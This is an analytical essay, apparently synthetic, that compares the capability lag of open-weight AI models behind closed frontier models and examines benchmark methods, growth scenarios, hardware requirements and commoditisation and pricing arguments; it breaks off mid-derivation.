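# Open-weight AI models a few months behind the frontier: commoditisation or continued rapid growth

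## What a fixed lag means and why it leads to two different futures

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, the numbers that turn an input into an output, and run the model on their own hardware. A closed model is available to outsiders only through its developer's products or interfaces, if at all. Since 2025 the best open-weight models, most of them from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have matched what the best closed models could do some months earlier. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold the lead with closed models.

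People draw opposite conclusions from that delay. Some expect it to lead to commoditisation, in which buyers treat rival models as interchangeable and competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running them. Others think capability is growing so fast that a lead of a few months stays valuable to whoever holds it, and also dangerous. Both views can start from the same delay, so its length alone doesn't show which is right.

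The answer also matters to governments. In *Import AI 465*, a July 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark expected the next few years to be "defined by the gap between proprietary models and widely available models". He reasons that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies run the powerful models, so someone can intervene there by filtering requests or checking customers' identities. Downloadable weights remove that point of control. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has a stake in the issue, but that doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound.

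### Open weights, the frontier, the lag and the gap

"Open-weight" is a weaker condition than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of access. At one end are models that a company keeps entirely to itself. Next are models available through an app, then through an interface for programmers, then through an interface that also allows fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples). At the far end, a few projects publish weights, training data and code together. Developers of most downloadable models release the weights but keep the data and training code. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licences. Still, who can run a given capability depends mainly on who has access to the weights.

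Publishing weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can take down its copy, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies people have already saved. The level of capability available in open-weight form therefore never falls. Users can fine-tune away a model's trained refusals, and the developer can't make them install a fix, whereas a closed developer can patch a model, ban an account or withdraw the product.

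The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. The *public* frontier counts only released models, and closed developers don't always release their best ones. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of the public frontier, an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the internal model.

People often confuse the lag between closed and open-weight models with the capability gap between them. The lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in measured capability on a single date. On a graph of capability against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the gap is the vertical distance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured both for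 the first five months of 2026 and found an average lag of four months (six on a stricter test of catching up) and an average gap of 8 points on its capability index. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

### One lag, three growth paths

Write C(t) for frontier capability at time t, and L for the lag. If the lag is fixed, the capability of the best open-weight model at time t is C(t − L): whatever the frontier was L months ago. The gap is then

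C(t) − C(t − L),

which is simply what the frontier gained over the last L months. Put differently, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the frontier's average speed during that time. This is an idealisation. Real models arrive in jumps and no single number captures everything a model can do. But it is enough to show how one lag can lead to very different places.

If frontier capability stops rising, the gap falls to zero within L months, because open-weight models need only that long to reach the level where the frontier stopped. With a lag of 4.4 months, if the frontier stopped on 1 December 2026, open-weight models would catch up by the middle of April 2027. If progress at the frontier slows gradually, the gap shrinks gradually too.

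With linear growth, where the frontier gains b units every month, the gap stays at b × L. Buyers of the best closed model always get the same extra amount, though it is a shrinking fraction of the total.

If frontier capability grows exponentially, doubling every d months, a fixed lag of L months keeps the ratio of frontier to open-weight capability constant at 2^(L/d). The absolute gap is a fixed share of frontier capability, so it also doubles every d months. Open-weight models therefore keep pace in relative terms while falling further behind in absolute terms.

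Time horizons make this concrete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs for the task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model takes. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

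Suppose the frontier stands at 10 hours and doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, values close to recent measurements. The ratio is 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, which puts open-weight models at about 5.7 hours. A year later the frontier is at about 45 hours and open-weight models are at about 26. The lead has gone from roughly half a working day to more than two full ones. Now keep the lag and shorten the doubling time to two months:

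| Doubling time | Date | Frontier | Open-weight, 4.4 months behind | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Start | 10 hours | 5.7 hours | 4.3 hours | 1.7 |
| 5.5 months | A year later | 45 hours | 26 hours | 19 hours | 1.7 |
| 2 months | Start | 10 hours | 2.2 hours | 7.8 hours | 4.6 |
| 2 months | A year later | 640 hours | 139 hours | 501 hours | 4.6 |

Open-weight developers are 4.4 months behind in both halves of the table, but the halves differ in how much happens in that time.

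A two-month doubling time is faster than any METR has reported, but the measured figure has been moving in that direction. When METR (2026) re-estimated its trend in January with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days counting only from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. At a fixed lag of 4.4 months, those rates give ratios of about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.8. So if growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling quicker than the last, even the ratio widens at a fixed lag. The 89-day estimate is based on few models, and METR found that the trend shifts somewhat with the choice of tasks.

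The table is also more precise than any measurement could be. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the bottom rows are calculations rather than measurements. METR (2026) puts the usual error for a single model at about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat tighter, but with only one pair of models, a true ratio of 1.7 would still be hard to tell from no difference. A ratio of 4.6 would be much easier to detect.

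### The answer depends on the scale

The linear and exponential cases are largely the same description drawn on different axes. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, which is why Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons in a study of whether progress has sped up.

Its own index does something similar. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the frontier has risen in a straight line on this index, by 14 points a year. When the index launched, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Put those together and 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which happens to be METR's 131 days. So one set of advances produces a steady climb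 on one graph and an explosion on the other. A reader of the index would conclude that open-weight models are holding their distance. A reader of the time horizons would conclude that they lose ground every month. Both have read their graphs correctly. (The conversion held at launch, and it may have drifted since.)

The lag doesn't have this problem, because changing the capability scale doesn't change the dates. If an open-weight model reached GPT-5's level in a certain month, the month is the same whether that level is expressed as 150 points or two hours. Months are therefore a more reliable unit than points or ratios for tracking who is behind. For the same reason, the lag doesn't measure how much of a disadvantage it is to be behind.

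The result changes again on scales with an upper bound. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers, who spend exponentially more on computing each year, with developers on a fixed budget, who benefit only from better hardware and algorithms. It proves that the two groups eventually converge on any bounded measure, because both end up near the ceiling, where there is little left to gain. This happens even though the frontier group's effective computing power grows at a faster exponential rate, which lengthens the delay between the groups every year. A fixed lag is less of a disadvantage for the followers, so a ceiling must close the gap in that case too.

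Their example involves two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so over time the best model and a cheaper one become hard to tell apart. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with tolerable reliability. Task length has no upper limit, and the bigger model keeps its advantage.

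The two engineers may be using identical models. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task with success probability q has

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

steps. Halve the error rate and the feasible task length doubles. Say the open-weight model errs on 1% of steps and the frontier model on 0.5%. On a ten-step task they succeed 90% and 95% of the time, while their 50% horizons are about 69 and 138 steps. Some time later both error rates have fallen tenfold. On the ten-step task the scores are now 99.0% and 99.5%, a difference that few people would pay for. The horizons are about 690 and 1,390 steps, and the lead has grown from about 70 steps to about 700.

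Chess has already gone through this. More computing power still makes chess engines stronger, as measured by their ratings against one another. But as Fogelson and colleagues observe, any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing by using the best engine instead of a free one.

Convergence on a bounded scale can still take a while. Because the gap is the lag times the speed, it is widest when the frontier is in the steep middle of the curve and closes only near the top. A benchmark that no model could solve last year and every model will solve next year can show a very large gap this year. Some rewards, such as a contract that goes to the best-performing model, go entirely to the leader, even when the scores have nearly converged. And for a capability that matters once a model crosses a fixed threshold, as some dangerous ones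 may, the size of the gap hardly matters, because open-weight models cross the same threshold L months later.

Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's time horizon measures usefulness to buyers. The index's zero and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI cautions that the things people care about need not be linear in it. METR says that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A buyer's experience also depends heavily on the kind of work, since horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The link between capability and money may also be loose, since OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success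 rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

So a time-horizon ratio of 1.7 could be worth nothing to one buyer and a great deal to another. Benchmark data alone cannot show which kind of buyer dominates the market.

### Three questions that decide between the futures

If frontier progress stops, open-weight models catch up within a few months, however the gap is measured, and AI models become a commodity regardless of what buyers would have preferred. If progress continues, either future is still possible.

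The outcome depends partly on whether buyers keep paying for the best model. Capability can keep rising after further gains stop being useful to a particular buyer. This is true for the engineer who checks every few hours, whom an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier will serve well. If most spending comes from such buyers, models become a commodity even while capability grows rapidly. Buyers' choices also affect progress itself. Frontier developers can keep raising their spending on computing only while revenue grows fast enough to justify it, which is why Fogelson and colleagues single out revenue as an especially important measure of AI capabilities. If customers stop paying more for more capability, developers will find it harder to fund the next increase, and capability could plateau too.

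The model above assumes a fixed lag L, but the lag could change. If it fell to zero, 2^(L/d) would fall to 1, making models interchangeable even under exponential growth. If it doubled to 8.8 months, the ratio in the worked example would rise from 1.7 to about 3. Frontier companies could cause such an increase by keeping their advances in algorithms and data to themselves.

With exponential growth, the ratio of the frontier's time horizon to that of open-weight models depends on the lag divided by the doubling time, so a shorter lag does not prove that open-weight models are catching up. If the lag fell from six months to three while the doubling time fell from six months to two, the frontier's advantage in time horizon would still grow from 2-fold to about 2.8-fold.

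## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Estimates of the lag differ by a factor of four even for a single model. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its own test results showed the model level with closed models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used different tests and found the model about eight months behind. Much of the disagreement over the lag comes from the choice of tests and from less visible choices, such as what counts as catching up and on which day to measure.

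### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average of the lags it calculated for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest index score so far and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The day's lag is the time elapsed since that date.

The researchers used a bootstrap to define "significantly better". Because an index score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results, they redrew that set at random many times, with some results repeated and others left out, and recalculated every model's score each time. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up with a past frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws.

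That rule is lenient, since a model that scores lower in 94 out of 100 redraws still passes. The scores are also quite uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the index, but its interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central estimates for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Comparing two models within the same redraw removes some of this noise. The stricter test requires the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, and it gives a lag of six months.

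The six-month figure fits better with the average gap of 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, and it gains fewer than 5 in four months. So six or seven months is a better single estimate from this study of how far open-weight models trail the frontier than the four months people quote.

In an earlier study from October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. That average covers almost three years, from January 2023, while the newer average covers five months and a handful of important releases. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the lag is growing.

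### The lag on release day and afterwards

Epoch AI's average includes the weeks in which no new open-weight model appears. Other trackers measure the lag only when one is released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) does this with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It takes the 23 of 324 open-weight models that scored higher than every open-weight model before them, and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, came 3.4 months after GPT-5.4. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind.

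The lag looks shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Sebastian Raschka, a language model researcher, keeps a tracker that shows this. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 at release and 93 days behind by 3 December 2026.

K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the frontier when it was released in mid-July. Unless another open-weight model passed K3 in the meantime, the lag on Raschka's scale had grown to roughly 200 days by early November, when the release of K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The lag averaged about five months over that cycle, but a single day's reading could have been anywhere from two months to nearly seven.

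All these methods measure the lag backward, from an open-weight model to the earlier date when a closed model did as well. The lag can also be measured forward, from a closed model to the later date when an open-weight model matches it. Both methods give the same lag for any one pair of models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag was 4.3 months on the benchmarks where R1 matched o1-preview. That lag is dated January 2025 when measured backward and September 2024 when measured forward.

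Nobody can know the forward-looking lag for today's best closed model until an open-weight model matches it. Averaging the recent forward-looking lags that have already ended is misleading, because only the fast catch-ups to recent closed models have had time to finish. The lag would therefore seem to shrink even if nothing had changed. Backward-looking lags avoid this bias, which is the main reason to prefer them for comparisons over time.

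### Public tests and held-out tests

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were not publicly available: ARC-AGI-2, a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θ_i and each question j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

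p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual answers. It converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 mean that GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds.

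Only some of the tests show a difference of that size. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. V4 Pro trailed by much more on two tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report, scoring 44% against 78% on PortBench and 46% against 79% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

The same split appears on a larger set of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. The lag here is the time between a closed model crossing a score threshold (usually set every five percentage points) and an open-weight model crossing the same one. In 2026, it was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Both lags had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

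The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers train towards public tests. They can do this without copying the answers, by building practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and training on those. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible and warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too short as a result. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suspects that leading Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than American closed developers do, because they want to be seen as right behind the frontier. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their standing to overfitting, and calls the models strong.

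Public and private tests differ in more than secrecy, and some of the other differences exaggerate the lag. Private tests are often newer and harder, and that difficulty probably explains some of the apparent effect of secrecy. V4 Pro also did badly on difficult hacking challenges, 32% against 71%, though CAISI took those from a university's training platform rather than writing them in secret. Scores on the mathematics tests are so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly show a lag of any length.

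Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can also lower the scores. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI served V4 Pro itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test. Private tests are less private when the model is closed, since anyone testing it through its normal interface has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

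Even with those allowances, the private results are the better guide to how a model handles work it hasn't seen before, which is what most buyers will give it. The eight-month figure is approximate, though, because another reasonable weighting of CAISI's five fields would have produced a different lag. CAISI weighted them equally, so one hacking test counted as much as three mathematics competitions together.

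The size of the gap also depends on which skills are tested. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports September 2026 results in which Kimi K3 ranked first for building web interfaces and almost tied with OpenAI's Sol on automated tasks, at 88.3 against 88.8. It trailed Claude Fable 5 on fixing real software faults, at 81.2 against 86.6. Its largest deficit was in professional knowledge work, and it also did worse with very long texts. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, close to its figure for cyber capabilities.

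Lambert expects this unevenness to persist because the skills that benchmarks cover change every 12 to 18 months. Developers of closed models are moving into areas such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is harder to get and good tests are scarce. If open-weight models are further behind in these areas, the current indices would largely fail to show it.

The indices also miss closed models that nobody outside the company can use. The lag can be several months longer when measured from the end of training instead of the release date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. These delays can't simply be added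 to the lag, because open-weight developers also take time to release their models after training. The lag changes only by the difference between the two delays, and few outsiders know how long open-weight developers wait.

### The hardware a downloaded model needs

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. Its September update also estimated, by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but this estimate is in line with what others have found.

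That comparison is between hosted services, however. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but most people who do can't run it. The weights alone take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and for several machines to handle production traffic.

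A user can rent it from a hosting company instead. That works for many businesses, but users who need to keep the model on their own premises face a longer lag. On Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Intelligence Index, 10 points below the top. The best that fits on one GPU scored 40, 23 points below the top.

Those points translate roughly into months. On nearly the same version of the index, yaroslavvb lists GPT-5.4 as the first closed model to reach 51, in March 2026, so the best one-server model in September was at most about six months behind. The closest estimate for one GPU is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the frontier within a year.

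By November 2026, the spread in scores among open-weight models had become very wide. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, a score of 46. The next best, Tencent's Hy4, scores 35, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has about a hundredth of K3.1 Pro's parameters, scores 20. The short lag reported in headlines depends on one very large model. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the best open-weight score would be 11 points lower.

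### Whether the lag is fixed

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They define three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each one. They use different benchmarks for each era because old tests eventually can't distinguish between new models. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

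There are three data points, and the last shows a halving only if the gap is measured from Opus 4.5. A fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third. The gap also depends on the benchmarks used. R1's first version had already matched o1-preview on some tests after 4.3 months.

A bigger problem is that the first model of an era doesn't stay at the frontier. According to the same source, a leading closed model came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era, while OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 51 days in the agent era. Open-weight developers caught up with Opus 4.5 in fewer months than with o1-preview, but it took them about three release intervals, compared with about two for o1-preview.

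Estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute are also evidence that the lag is shrinking. The institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The ranges overlap, but both ends of the newer one are lower.

The lag in Raschka's tracker hasn't fallen steadily. HeadTopics reports that it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its release in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Tests by Cloutier and colleagues cast doubt on the Llama figure. They found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 that December.

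Mozilla's fit contains a forecast of its own. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calculates that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. Two exponential curves with different doubling times must cross. If open-weight models are now g doublings short, they catch up after

g / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ g / 0.075 months.

The value of g depends on how the 4.4-month lag is measured. If open-weight models are now at the level closed models reached 4.4 months ago, g is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, and the curves cross in late July 2027, 10.7 months after Mozilla's data ends on 1 September 2026. If open-weight models instead need another 4.4 months to reach closed models' current level, g is 4.4/3.9, or about 1.13, and the curves cross after 15.1 months, in early December 2027.

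On the backward-looking version, the lag shrinks by about 0.4 months every month. Extended into the past, the curves give a lag of more than nine months in September 2025. That is believable for time horizons, since METR's evaluation of Kimi K2 in November 2025 gave it a horizon of about an hour, similar to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. But for September 2024 the curves give a lag of more than 14 months, longer than any in yaroslavvb's record (which uses a different scale). So open-weight models may well have been catching up on time horizons for a while, but the trend may not go back far. After the curves cross, they show open-weight models pulling ahead of closed ones by an ever-growing margin. That would require open-weight developers to overtake the developers they have been following, which is a different task from catching up.

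It is too early to test this forecast. The curves give a lag of about 3.1 months by early December 2026, which matches the 93 days on Raschka's tracker. But that match depends on K3.1 Pro, which was only a month old. Just before its release, the same tracker would have given a lag more than twice as long.

Open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, half-jokingly extended this trend in a straight line in *Prediction*, which implied that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two, but it had risen moderately on most of the other tests.

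Open-weight models had not caught up with the frontier by 3 December, when Raschka's tracker scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. The flat trend across 18 benchmarks has predicted the gap much better than the falling trend in one index.

Forecasts that the gap will soon close are common because each major open-weight release brings the lag to a low point, and extending the trend from there takes it to zero. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open model starts a discussion about how open models have never been closer to the frontier. In July 2026, just after Kimi K3 came out, a technology executive told NDTV that there would soon be no gap.

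By late November the talk had turned the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, and suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the US government tightens its limits on access to chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their own models' outputs. In April the gap had been 6 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The year's scores look like a dramatic reversal:

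| 2026 | Leading closed model or close rival | Best open-weight model | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 | Artificial Analysis |
| 17 June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 | yaroslavvb |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 | Tom's Hardware |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, 53 | Kimi K3, 44 | 9 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 | Tom's Hardware |

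Most of that reversal can't be inferred from the table, because Artificial Analysis kept changing the index. Kimi K3's score fell from 57 to 44 between July and September because the company had replaced some of the tests, though the model hadn't changed. The November version is different again and includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Raschka uses a fixed version of a different index for this reason, and on that index the lag in early December was a typical three months.

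The nine-month figure is also a projection, based partly on Epoch AI's six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, which applies only to cyber capabilities. Standings from November can't rule the projection out, because new restrictions would take time to affect the models that developers release.

Since 2024, open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of about five months in general capability, measured on mostly public tests. The lag has varied between roughly two and seven months as models come out, but a constant average fits the record at least as well as a growing or shrinking one. With swings that large, a real change of a month or two in the average would be hard to detect within a single year. On tests that developers haven't been able to practise for, the lag is closer to eight months.

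## The case that models become a commodity

Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to five months on average, so anyone can download in December roughly what closed developers were selling in the summer. People who expect AI models to become a commodity think this leaves closed developers with very little to charge for. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

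Writers often conflate two predictions. One is a capability plateau, in which frontier models stop getting much better and open-weight models catch up within months. The other is a usefulness plateau, in which frontier models keep improving but most buyers already have a model good enough for their work and won't pay more for a better one.

### A plateau in capability or in usefulness

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that model capability is levelling off. Scores on language benchmarks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but the main scores rose by only 15 to 20 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while training cost well over ten times as much. Grogan says that each extra dollar was buying less of an advantage, while DeepSeek and others got similar results cheaply with published methods. Grogan concludes that pre-training, the long first stage in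 which a model learns from large amounts of text, no longer protects the companies that spend most on it from competition.

Those scores are weak evidence of a plateau, because gains have to shrink as a score approaches 100%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the rise from about 70% to GPT-4's 86.4% cut the share of wrong answers by more than half, from about 30% to under 14%. Grogan also observes that much recent progress has come from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. That may make it cheaper to catch up, but it's also a reason to expect progress to continue after pre-training slows. Frontier models have improved a great deal since Grogan wrote in March 2026.

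The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz had made a similar forecast from MMLU scores when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Scores were converging, and he argued that once a free model was as good as a paid one, "the value in the model layer should collapse". The best models did have little room left to improve on MMLU, but developers later made large gains on harder tests.

A plateau in usefulness is easier to defend because it doesn't require progress to stop. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), the industry analyst firm RedMonk argues that it is a mistake to wait for open-weight models to match the frontier. In November 2025, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were far more useful than any before them. RedMonk treats the Anthropic model, a version of Opus, as "good enough" and says open-weight models reached that level in the summer of 2026, or in April, depending on the definition.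 It accepts that closed models still lead, and the open-weight Kimi K3 came only tenth on one set of practical tests for agents. But RedMonk considers the remaining difference unimportant for many tasks.

Investors and open-model companies put it more bluntly. One investor told Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, described a more gradual process, as Inc. Russia (2026) reported. A company launches a product on an expensive model to reduce the technical risk. Once it has tens of thousands of users and a monthly AI bill to match, it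 adapts a cheaper model to do most of the work. If Zhao is right, frontier developers lose each customer's routine work just as it becomes large enough to be worth having. (Zhao's company earns money from that switch.)

RedMonk's threshold might rise. The November 2025 level was the frontier when RedMonk's "good enough" models came out, and buyers who had been content with older models upgraded to it. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) itself says that "what is frontier today is table stakes tomorrow". If buyers' minimum standard rises along with the frontier, open-weight models have to reach it again every few months. The standard is more likely to stay fixed for sorting documents, where accuracy has an upper limit, than for agents that write software, where jobs can keep getting longer.

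### How hosts compete the price down

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and charges $1 for an amount of work that costs 40 cents to run. Any cloud company can download the weights and run them on its own chips. It paid nothing for the training, so it can charge 80 cents and still make a profit. Another host can then charge 60 cents. Buyers have little reason to stay with one host when every host runs the same model, and they can switch easily. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423* page lists different companies that host the model, and the marketplace routes each request to one of them. The price ends up close to 40 cents, or below it if some hosts are more efficient than the developer.

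The Economist gave an example of this in July 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word) that its small V4 Flash model wrote, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18. For text that the model read, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Another host, Doubleword, charges $0.09 for reading and $0.18 for writing, according to its price list, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. Both prices are 36% lower than DeepSeek's. Doubleword halves the writing price for jobs that can wait a day. It also warns that its capacity for immediate answers is limited, so not every buyer could get the $0.18 price at once.

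DeepSeek's power to set prices was already limited for its earlier R1 model. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the cost of renting chips bounded the price once the weights were public.

Hosts also put pressure on the prices of closed models. Say a buyer values the closed model's work on a task at v_c and the open-weight model's at v_o, counting reliability and support as well as capability, and the prices are p_c and p_o. The buyer chooses the closed model only if v_c − p_c is at least v_o − p_o, which means

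p_c ≤ p_o + (v_c − v_o).

Competition among hosts pushes p_o down to running cost. The closed developer can then charge at most that cost plus whatever its extra quality is worth to the buyer. The extra quality disappears in a capability plateau, and in a usefulness plateau it remains but is worth close to nothing to most buyers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the economics of AI agents, points out that a believable alternative limits what a closed provider can charge even if that alternative has zero market share.

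The licence can prevent all this, however. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since it catches almost every cloud company. In late July, seven hosts were selling K3 on OpenRouter, and most charged the same $3 per million input tokens as Moonshot (Willison, 2026). The Economist reported that the average task in Artificial Analysis' tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with K3 and $2.75 with Claude Fable. So K3, the open-weight model closest to the frontier that month, was cheaper than its closed rivals, but competition between hosts hadn't driven its price down.

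### Earning back the cost of a model

Closed developers have to pay for training out of what they earn above running cost. Let F be what a developer spends on creating a model and m its monthly gross profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of running the model. In the strict commodity case that profit lasts until open-weight models catch up, L months after release, and then stops. The developer gets its money back only if

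m × L ≥ F.

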